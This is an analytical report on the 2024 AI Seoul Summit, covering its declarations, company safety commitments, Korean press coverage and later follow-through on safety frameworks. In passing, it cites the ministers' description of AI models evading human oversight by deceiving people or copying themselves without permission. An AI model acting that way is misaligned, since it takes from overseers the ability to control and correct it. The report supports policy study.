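# The May 2024 AI Seoul Summit as Judged in the Korean Press

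## What was agreed in Seoul, and what did Korea want from it?

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first evening, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired an online session of national leaders. On the second day, ministers met in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Governments and companies published five texts over the two days, none legally binding.

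The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on cooperating over the risks of AI, and the United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the participants wanted further summits every six months to keep pace with the technology. In *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), a notice on the South Korean foreign ministry's website, the country's science ministry called the next meeting a "mini virtual summit" and an interim review, with the full-scale successor to follow in France.

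### The five texts

The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. Its central claim is that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" and that talks on AI governance should cover all three. The leaders also favoured rules that become stricter as risk increases and that work across borders, and they backed the creation of safety institutes. The full text, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), uses verbs such as "recognize", "support" and "advocate", sets no deadline and creates no body to monitor the participants.

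The same signatories attached an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, on cooperation in the science of AI safety. It says governments might share information about what models can do, track incidents, or build tests together, but qualifies the whole list with "may include" and "where appropriate". Its firmest line is a "shared ambition to develop an international network", which in practice meant linking the safety institutes. The leaders again set no date. According to CSIS, Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes, following the US and the UK, and the European Commission's AI Office was to do the same job for the EU.

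Ministers of 27 countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. They represented all the signatories of the Declaration and newcomers such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The statement is the most specific of the three government texts. It describes two capabilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving real help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe.

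That plan has the only deadline in the government texts for the governments' own work, and the deadline is not binding. The ministers adopted an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, so a government that brought no proposal to Paris would not have broken any commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a press release from the closing day, described the result more strongly, as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

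The rest of the Ministerial Statement deals with access to AI for small firms and universities, digital education, and energy use. One passage encourages low-power AI chips. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, had pressed for these at Bletchley, and they were the headline when The Asia Business Daily reported the text in *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*. (The newspaper counted "28 countries", taking the EU as one.)

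China attended the ministers' session in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. The Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability* lists China at the session. So does *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which does not include China among the countries that adopted the statement. The British release also reports that China took part in person and joined the discussion of safety, and does not name it among the signatories. China could not have signed the leaders' texts, because the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' session. It had been a party to the Bletchley Declaration six months before. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria all adopted the ministers' statement, though none of them is among the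 main participants on the Japanese ministry's list.

### The company commitments

On the first day, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Samsung and Naver, which runs the country's largest search portal, are Korean. Zhipu is Chinese, although the Chinese government itself signed nothing in Seoul.

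Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the time of the French summit. The full text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered duties. In plain words, a company undertakes to:

1. assess the risks of a model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of how well its safeguards work;
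2. set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and watch how near a model comes;
3. say how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
4. lay down in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme case neither develop nor deploy the model;
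5. keep investing in its ability to do all this;
6. assign staff, responsibilities and money inside the company;
7. report publicly on how it is carrying out the first six duties, except where that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information;
8. explain what part outsiders play, "if at all", in checking its assessments.

The fourth duty is the one that newspapers quoted, and it is a strong promise on its face. But the company itself draws the line, measures the distance to it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text describes the commitments as voluntary, and there is no penalty for a company that ignores them. What an outsider can check is the publication duty, because on the day of the French summit a framework either exists or does not. (Several companies missed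 the date, a matter for a later section.)

Press summaries tended to simplify the promise. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) reported that companies would not develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if they could not mitigate the risks. The actual promise covers any severe risk, including loss of control, and takes effect at a threshold each company sets for itself.

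The duties apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A firm whose models trail the leaders could sign in good faith and then argue that the duties covered none of its models. This matters for judging the two Korean signatories, neither of which was then an obvious rival to OpenAI or Google. Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris meeting, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

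The Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate document, came a day later at the AI Global Forum, a side event. Fourteen companies signed it, six of them Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cisco joined in August 2024. Eight companies, including Naver and Samsung, signed both documents, while Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed only the pledge.

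The signatories of the Business Pledge promise safety research, internal risk management, help for start-ups, internships, and services for vulnerable groups. They set no thresholds, no date, and no condition under which they would stop. Even the more concrete items are loosely worded. The Korea Times reported the science minister as saying that the companies agreed to identify AI-generated content with watermarks, but the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits them only to "work towards the development of methodologies where appropriate". Lee himself called the pledge voluntary. Some Korean articles in English also use "pledge" for the first-day commitments, so the number of companies is the safer way to tell which document a journalist means. Sixteen companies signed the first-day commitments, the ones with thresholds, and fourteen signed the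 general pledge.

### What the Korean government wanted

Korean officials were open about their aims, the first of which was to broaden the agenda beyond safety, the focus of the Bletchley summit. *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that Song Sang-hoon, a senior science ministry official, said Korea would present safety, innovation and inclusion to the world as the three goals of AI governance. Korea achieved this on the first evening, since the Declaration is built around those three goals. The change may not have been a gain, however, and CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive.

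The second aim was to take a leading part in writing the rules. After Bletchley, Lee had promised to make every effort to ensure that Korea could "lead normative discussions on AI" alongside Britain. Yoon had given speeches on digital norms in New York and Paris, and in September 2023 his government issued a Digital Bill of Rights, a statement of five principles. The foreign minister, Cho (2024), said in *Opening Remarks* at the AI Global Forum that Korea could "help shape the rules of the road", and warned that a patchwork of national regulations would burden industry. But the government did not want strict norms. Its delegation at Bletchley had told other governments that it favoured minimal regulation, so as not to hold back the industry's growth. At the time of the summit Korea had no general AI law.

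The most concrete promise was a Korean safety institute. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) said that Korea planned to launch one as "a node of the global network". The next day Lee said it would be based at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute in Daejeon, according to *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), a Maeil Business Newspaper article on the Daum portal. Neither man gave an opening date.

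Korea also wanted to raise its rank in AI. At a meeting in April 2024, Yoon had announced that Korea would become one of the "G3", the three leading countries in AI technology, with 9.4 trillion won of investment in AI and AI chips by 2027. He also linked the coming summit there to Korean leadership on ethical standards for AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon: "AI Semiconductor Leap to G3"* (2024). His science secretary, Park Sang-ook, connected the two goals in a briefing on 20 May, which the Korea JoongAng Daily covered in *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week*, on Daum. Park said that leadership on norms, won through the summit, would raise Korea's influence and "lay the foundation for leapfrogging into an AI G3 country".

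This is the least argued step in the Korean case. Chairing a summit may help a country be heard on rules, but it does not obviously supply the chips, researchers and capital needed for a top-three place. Even so, the government that succeeded Yoon's kept his top-three goal in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028.

Taken together with the promises that Korea sponsored as co-host, these aims give five expectations against which to judge what followed:

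1. Later summits keep innovation and inclusivity on the agenda beside safety.
2. Korea plays a visible part in writing international AI rules, so that other governments take up its proposals or build on the Seoul texts.
3. Korea opens its AI safety institute, and the institute works within the international network.
4. Korea reaches the top three in AI, or moves measurably closer.
5. The sixteen companies publish their safety frameworks, and governments produce proposals on risk thresholds, before the French summit.

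We can give a fairly plain yes or no on whether the institute, the frameworks and the threshold proposals were delivered, but not on whether Korea gained influence over rules. The top-three goal is also hard to judge, because neither Yoon in April nor Park in May said whose ranking would count.

### Whose verdict is it?

Judgements of the summit in Korean newspapers carry different weight depending on the type of article. An unsigned editorial (사설) gives the outlet's opinion, while a column or guest article gives its author's. The joint piece by Yoon and Sunak in favour of global AI standards, which the JoongAng Ilbo ran on 20 May 2024, is therefore not the newspaper's opinion of their summit. News reports are easy to misread because so many of them repeat an official's assessment. *President Yoon: "Safe, Innovative, and Inclusive AI Ecosystem is Important"*, in The Asia Business Daily, described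 the AI summits as the only leaders' forum for AI governance as a whole, but it was quoting the presidential office, which was describing its own event. Other reports are harder to classify. *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald news story on Daum, said that the meeting "marked a significant advancement from the previous year" without attributing the judgement to anyone. Because the sentence is a reporter's, it carries some weight, but much less than an editorial would.

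## How did Korean media judge the summit at the time?

Four Korean newspapers, The Asia Business Daily, The Korea Herald, the Korea JoongAng Daily and The Korea Times, covered the summit in English-language reports, mostly in the words of the host governments. Reporters clearly gave their own judgement only twice, in a sentence of praise in The Korea Herald and a sceptical preview in The Asia Business Daily. Six civil society groups made sharper criticisms the day before the summit opened. Searches found no Korean editorial or independent column on the summit from May or June 2024, but the searches covered very little Korean-language news from those months, so these reports cannot be taken to represent the Korean press as a whole.

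### The presidential office's assessment

In a news report on 21 May, The Asia Business Daily printed claims the presidential office had made that day about the summit. The office said national leaders had reached their first agreement, whereas Bletchley had produced only a ministers' text. It also said that adding innovation and inclusion had made the AI summits "the only summit-level platform discussing comprehensive AI governance". Yoon's spokesperson, Kim Soo-kyung, said the president believed the meeting had raised global AI governance to a new level. The newspaper quoted nobody from outside the summit on these claims.

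The claim about leaders holds within the series of AI summits but is weaker outside it. The G7 leaders had already discussed the risks of AI at Hiroshima in May 2023, and the Seoul Declaration itself supports the code of conduct for AI developers that came out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The higher rank also meant fewer backers. Ten countries and the European Union supported the leaders' text in Seoul, compared with 28 countries and the EU for Bletchley's declaration. The text that 27 countries agreed on the next day was again by ministers. The newspaper listed the governments behind the Declaration but did not mention that there were fewer than at Bletchley.

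In a second report, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* (22 May), the presidential office repeated the contrast with Bletchley and presented hosting as proof of Korea's determination to lead. An unnamed official also told the newspaper that the government aimed to open its safety institute before the end of 2024 but was still discussing the budget.

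Foreign observers praised Korea's role in more modest terms. Ramage (2024), in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, called the country "an important facilitator", a lesser role than leader. His publisher, the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, filed the same text under the US law on foreign agents, so it is poor evidence of independent opinion. In *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada credited the event with strengthening Korea's position, but added that the country's trouble passing its own AI bill showed how hard it is to turn pledges into action.

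The two Korean ministers gave their closing verdicts in The Asia Business Daily on 23 May. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister, hoped to carry the results to France and create a "Seoul Effect". Cho Tae-yul, the foreign minister, said that the Declaration and the Statement of Intent offered a new standard for international talks, and that the Statement contained concrete action plans on safety. That description is generous, because the Statement is loosely worded. Cho also said that Korea had given the various international initiatives on AI a common direction, though nobody could know at the time whether other governments would follow it.

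### What the newspapers put first

The Korea JoongAng Daily's news report of 21 May, *Global tech giants pledge safety commitments at AI summit in Seoul*, on Daum News, opens with the sixteen companies and credits Korea and Britain with having "secured" their promises. It draws largely on a British government statement. The report includes the most demanding part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. It also includes comments from Sunak, Yoon and Lee on the importance of the summit, but none from critics.

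The Korea Times, in a news report the next day, led with the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a more general promise by fourteen companies. It gave the frontier commitments two sentences and left out the thresholds, so readers learned hardly anything about when a company must stop. Timing explains some of the difference, since the pledge was the news of the second day. But The Korea Times also took a different view of what mattered. It covered watermarks and shared benefits, presented innovation and inclusion as Seoul's addition to Bletchley, and said the purpose was to spread the message that AI services should leave no one behind.

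The Korea Herald's report of 22 May, on Daum, began with the leaders' Declaration. There, the reporter called the summit "a significant advancement from the previous year" because the Declaration showed greater international effort to identify the risks of AI and stressed that different countries' rules should work together. The first reason is weak, because the governments at Bletchley had already agreed that frontier AI carried substantial risks. The second is better, though she did not compare the two declarations to show how much had changed.

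The same report contains the closest thing in this coverage to a substantive worry about the industry. Lee Hae-jin, the founder of Naver, told the leaders that if only a few AI models dominate, they will shape how future generations see history and culture. He wanted many models suited to their own regions, and offered Naver's help to countries that want "sovereign AI", meaning AI under their own control. This was both a serious point and a sales pitch, and The Korea Herald repeated the company's account without comment.

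### The objection of six civil society groups

On 20 May, six Korean organisations sent the press a joint statement in Korean and English. They were the digital committee of Lawyers for a Democratic Society (Minbyun), People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, a committee of Cultural Action, and a campaign for free health care. They welcomed the idea of an international meeting on the risks of AI and hoped it would move from abstract principles to rules with some effect.

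The groups complained that the organisers had not even invited civil society groups critical of the government's AI policy, and that the official website did not properly disclose how the summit would run or which groups would be there. They argued that the public would find it hard to trust rules made in this way. Their statement was harsher in Korean than in English. In Korean, they accused the organisers of damaging the value of inclusion "from the start" (처음부터), which faults the summit's design. In English, they wrote that the summit "inadvertently undermines" inclusion, which sounds closer to an oversight.

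The groups also disputed what inclusion means. Lee Jong-ho had promised to share the benefits of AI and to respect cultural and linguistic diversity. The groups answered that developing countries and vulnerable people should have a say in governing AI, and that a government that treats them as recipients or customers is not including them. They wanted an open forum instead of "an elite club of a few developed countries".

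A briefing on the same day lends them some support. The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable in Global South* (2024), on Daum News, reported a presidential official as saying that the developed countries at the summit would discuss expanding AI in the Global South, which the newspaper defined as including all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea. By that definition, Singapore was the only Global South country among the ten whose leaders adopted the Declaration. The ministers' statement had wider support, and the text from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications names Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among the governments behind it. The charge that the summit was an elite club therefore fits the first day much better than the second.

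Searches found no news report of the statement by the six Korean groups that wanted an invitation, and no direct government reply to it. The closest thing to a reply is a report in The Asia Business Daily on 23 May that 22 people from companies, academia and civil society joined the ministers' session. The newspaper named five companies and no civil society organisation. Even a long list of names would not have settled the matter, since the organisers could have invited some groups and still left out the government's critics. The complaint itself rests on the six groups' own account.

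Seoul was probably not unusual in this. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), a foreign assessment of the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, found that civil society and academics still had little meaningful role in them.

### Were voluntary promises enough?

The six groups called on the newly elected National Assembly to pass a law that would effectively control the risks of AI, and on governments to agree on international rules that companies could not evade. They also accused the science ministry of contradicting itself. The ministry said that it had to prevent the abuse of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), yet it defended the lack of penalties in the pending AI bill by saying that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry". The groups questioned why a duty to control risks was excessive,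 and noted that the European Union had passed an AI act and that the US president had issued an executive order.

The hosts argued that a common promise from the companies was worth having, but never claimed that it was binding. The Korea JoongAng Daily's preview, on Daum, quotes an article, apparently the one Yoon and Sunak wrote together, in which the hosts planned to ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk" and wanted global standards to prevent "a race to the bottom". In a press statement on 21 May, which Daum News quoted, Sunak called it a "world first" that so many leading AI companies from so many places had accepted the same commitments.

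This answer is partly fair, because the sixteen firms included American, Chinese, French, Emirati and Korean ones, and no single parliament could easily have put them all under one set of rules. But Sunak also said that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability, and a text without penalties cannot ensure either. The six groups were asking for a Korean law, and an international promise by companies did not make one unnecessary.

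Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a different argument at the AI Global Forum on 22 May. He said that governments should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development"*. His examples included medical devices and political deepfakes. He and the six groups might have partly agreed about deepfakes. But his principle fits badly with the two dangers that the ministers described the same day, help with chemical or biological weapons and escape from human oversight. Both depend on what a model can do, whatever product a company builds on it, which is why the frontier commitments require tests of the model before release. The newspaper reported the speech without mentioning this conflict.

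### Was the summit too small?

The most sceptical Korean report was a preview that The Asia Business Daily published on 20 May, before the summit began. It expected a smaller event than Bletchley because the leaders would meet online, and less attention because France would host a full summit in person early the next year. It also reported that two people would not attend. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor often called the godfather of AI, had an injury that made it hard to fly. Linda Griffin, who ran public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was concentrating on the event in France. Only Griffin's absence is evidence about the summit, because the larger meeting due within the year gave busy people a reason to skip this one.

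Foreign journalists made more of the summit's small size. The Associated Press's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* (Kim and Chan, 2024) called it "a low-key follow-up". Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* took a "drastically reduced guest list" as a sign that interest in AI safety was fading. A guest article on the British technology site UKTN, *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024), also expected a muted event, but conceded that the organisers had always intended a mini version of Bletchley. Korea's science ministry had also expected a small online meeting as early as November 2023, so the summit's size is weak evidence that interest faded over the following six months. CSIS also called it a "mini summit", and judged that it had kept up the momentum from Bletchley.

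The Asia Business Daily counted 19 delegations, including the EU, at the ministers' session, down from 29 at Bletchley. Support for the ministers' statement fell much less, because several governments backed it without being listed as present. The most important loss was China, which attended but did not sign. The companies were still interested, and Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all joined the leaders by video.

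The online format left little room for argument, a drawback the newspapers did not discuss. The leaders' session was scheduled to last from 8:30 to 10 in the evening. Ten countries, the EU, the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and eleven private organisations took part, so each would have had under four minutes to speak. The Asia Business Daily wrote that the leaders and executives "brainstormed" about reducing risks and sharing benefits, but ninety minutes is enough for little more than reading out statements and approving a declaration that officials have already drafted.

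### Did the wider agenda weaken the safety work?

In his opening remarks, according to the foreign ministry's unofficial translation, Yoon said he was hosting the leaders' session to expand the scope of the Bletchley talks. He closed the session by arguing that governments must balance the risks of AI against its opportunities. His prime minister, Han Duck-soo, went further at the AI Global Forum and treated safety as good for business, which would mean that a summit need not choose between safety and innovation. The Korea Times quoted him as calling safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market".

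CSIS gave some credit to the opposing view, that the new subjects would crowd out safety. An editorial on the Daum portal, *Strengthen AI safety* (2023), had taken a safety-first position in Korea's English-language news after Bletchley. It urged Korea to minimise the risks of frontier technology and warned that there was "little preparation in place" for its most destructive threats.

Before the summit began, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of the presidential National Security Office, said in the Korea Herald preview on Daum News that the leaders' session would "focus more on responding to the related risks and negative side effects". Another official in that report gave an example of the risks that worried the government: fake news made with deepfakes, as a threat to freedom and democracy. That danger is real, but it is different from the one discussed at Bletchley, the sudden and poorly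 understood abilities of frontier models. The Korean government had widened the meaning of safety and added two other goals alongside it.

Judging by the summit texts, the charge that innovation and inclusion diluted the work on safety is mostly wrong. Bletchley had ended in a general promise to cooperate, while Seoul produced company thresholds, a condition for stopping development and the ministers' account of two dangerous capabilities. The charge is stronger as a claim about attention, because the ministers also had to discuss energy, the environment and employment in a single afternoon. Afterwards, The Asia Business Daily led with low-power chips and summarised the ministers' work on safety as a need to prepare for all kinds of AI risk. It did not mention thresholds.

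The six Korean groups thought inclusion was a proper aim and accused the government of failing at it. They never objected to the wider agenda, and they wanted rules on deepfakes as much as on any future model. Returning to Bletchley's narrower programme would have satisfied the critics who feared dilution, but the six groups would still have been excluded.

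## What became of the international promises?

The sixteen companies had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. At most nine published a finished document in time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a policy by March, but two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had joined only after Seoul. The other ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's policy was a draft, in a file dated 20 February.

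The count had not risen by December 2025, when METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed the same ten companies and no longer marked xAI's framework as a draft. Of the other six signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised the rules it already followed, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Searches found no later count, so ten of sixteen is the best current figure.

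### What the companies wrote down

METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, several of which match duties in the Seoul text. The fourth duty, the summit's best-known promise, requires conditions for stopping both development and deployment. Only six of the sixteen signatories had set both: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Naver had set conditions only for deployment, and Cohere and xAI had set neither.

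The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, was harsher. It announced on 19 February 2025 that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short, and its press release includes no reply from any of them. Such grades depend a good deal on who assigns them. METR found eight of its nine elements in Meta's policy, but it recorded only whether each element was present. The Midas Project also assessed quality, and called the risk thresholds vague at every company. The searches for this report did not cover how Korean newspapers treated these charges, so the gap is not evidence that they were indifferent.

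*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve developers, also supports the complaint about vagueness. It found the wording too loose for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored only 54%, three times the median. This vagueness matters more than it did in 2024 because lawmakers have begun to use these frameworks in legislation.

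A published policy also doesn't prove that a company follows it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at five American signatories in November 2025. Two said in their survey answers that they had put most of their framework into practice, and one was still doing so. The institute could not tell whether the other two had. In July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety work as a whole, ranked Anthropic first and gave xAI and Mistral failing grades.

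Companies may also rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's policy since October 2024. Naver has rewritten its framework only once, but the new document has a different purpose.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver published its first AI safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. Naver (2024) named two dangers: loss of control, which it defined as AI "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, for example to make biochemical weapons.

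Naver planned separate measures against loss of control and misuse. It would review its most capable systems for loss-of-control risks every three months, or sooner if performance had grown sixfold, using computing power as a rough measure of performance. To prevent misuse, it sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards. It would release a general-purpose system with a high need only once the safeguards were ready. It would release a special-purpose system with a low need only to authorised users, and would not release one with a high need.

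That is a real condition for withholding a system, and more than several larger companies had written. But Naver committed to a review after a sixfold jump in performance without defining which test results would be too dangerous. METR therefore found no capability threshold in the framework. It also found no measures to protect model weights from theft and no condition for halting development.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, covers services instead of models. The company now sorts risks into nine categories by who might be harmed (users, other members of society, or the "AI service ecosystem") and what is at stake (life and physical safety, economic value, or fair treatment). For the riskiest services, it promises an impact assessment before launch and more evaluation afterwards. The framework no longer covers loss of control or biochemical weapons, and it drops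 the three-monthly review and the rule against deployment. Naver still promises to decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but does not say what happens if it fails.

Naver's reasons are sensible but limited. Its services now combine its own models with other companies' models, and the same model can be harmless in a weather service and risky in a shopping agent. The AI Basic Act has also come into force, and Naver's new framework uses the law's category of "high-impact" AI. Naver has improved in some ways. It has had a dedicated safety centre since March 2026, consults outside experts and promises regular progress reports. It might argue that none of its models still counts as frontier AI, but it does not do so in the document. It now promises less on severe risks than it did in 2024.

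Korean reporters did not mention the loss. Park Seo-rin (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, presented the change as a widening of safety to include user protection. Lee So-hyun (2026), in Edaily's *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, described it the same way. Both quoted only Naver's policy lead, Song Dae-seop, and wrote that Naver had unveiled the original framework at the AI Seoul Summit, although the document is dated mid-June. ZDNet Korea had reported poor grades for foreign companies a day earlier, in a headline about a safety report card on which the best of nine AI companies got a C+. The report card was probably the Future of Life Institute's index.

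Coverage in the autumn was also friendly. In September Naver published a report on how it was applying the new framework, which Newspim's *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (2026) announced as a company publication. The headline of Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) cited 110 risks and 10,000 checks, figures that measure effort but do not show what Naver would refuse to launch. Newsway's *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로* (2026) described Naver and Kakao as moving, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from checking themselves towards outside verification. This is relevant to the eighth Seoul commitment, to explain what part outsiders play, though Kakao never signed the frontier commitments.

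### Samsung and the Business Pledge

Samsung Electronics' *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs directly on consumer devices. Samsung describes how it records the origin and quality of its data, scores models on public tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a "red team" attack the models to find weaknesses. If the team finds a weakness, the developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators then plan a second assessment.

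This is ordinary product safety, and it is useful, but Samsung names neither of the dangers that the ministers described in Seoul. It sets no threshold for severe risk and no condition under which it would stop developing or releasing a model. METR mentions the document but leaves it out of its count of frontier policies, which seems right. Neither Samsung nor Naver has defended itself by arguing that its models are less advanced than the world's best. Samsung would have the stronger case, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to match them.

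On its *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung Electronics says it joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing its framework at the time of the Paris summit. But the duty to publish a framework by then came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung also signed. The company does not mention those commitments on the page, or that it had promised thresholds.

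There is little other evidence of what came of the Business Pledge, and no tracker comparable to METR's seems to exist for it. According to The Asia Business Daily, the fourteen companies also promised closer cooperation with AI safety institutes, and Naver lists Korea's institute among its partners in the 2026 framework. It is unclear whether the pledge contributed to that partnership. Searches found no Korean article that later checked whether the fourteen companies had kept their promises.

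### The network of safety institutes

*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reported that only the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore had established safety institutes when the leaders adopted the Seoul Statement of Intent. The network the leaders wanted therefore had few institutes to connect.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the summit. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the leaders' texts. Germany and Italy had signed them but took part only through the EU. The members have since tested models together, including in several languages and as agents that carry out tasks by themselves. In December 2025 they renamed the group the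 International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

This is a better result than the leaders' loose wording required. But the network's new name drops the word "safety" and describes technical work that governments can support without agreeing on which risks matter or what to do about them. We did not search Korean reporting on the network, so we do not know how newspapers there rated it.

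### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The final statement from Paris commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and took note of the companies' voluntary commitments. It contained no risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by then. The United States declined to sign it, as did Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit with Korea nine months earlier.

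The subjects Korea added in Seoul stayed on the agenda, and the French hosts gave them more room, which could be called a success for Korea. One could also argue that adding them let safety drop off the agenda, but showing that would take more evidence than the order of events. The Seoul texts were more specific on safety than Bletchley's, and the French and Indian governments had their own reasons for their priorities. Korea's share of the responsibility or credit is therefore hard to establish.

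The Korean press coverage reviewed for this report also doesn't answer the question. The searches did not include coverage of the Paris or New Delhi summits, and a single search of recent Korean news found no articles looking back on the Seoul summit.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 24 July 2026, President Lee Jae Myung, Yoon's successor, delivered the *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee Jae Myung, 2026) to American and Korean business leaders in California. It did not mention the Seoul Declaration or the 2024 summit. Despite the similar name, it is a speech by one president, and no other government signed it.

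Lee promised that Korea would be an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, put AI to use faster than anyone else, help other countries develop AI suited to their languages and industries, and make AI responsible and human-centred. Innovation and inclusivity, two of the Seoul summit's three goals, ran through the speech. Safety, the third, got one sentence, in which Lee hoped to share Korea's experience of putting "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into practice under the AI Basic Act. He did not mention severe risks, company thresholds or safety institutes. Lee was speaking to investors and chip buyers, which partly explains the choice, but Yoon's government had also wanted to sell chips and had used a safety summit to help do so.

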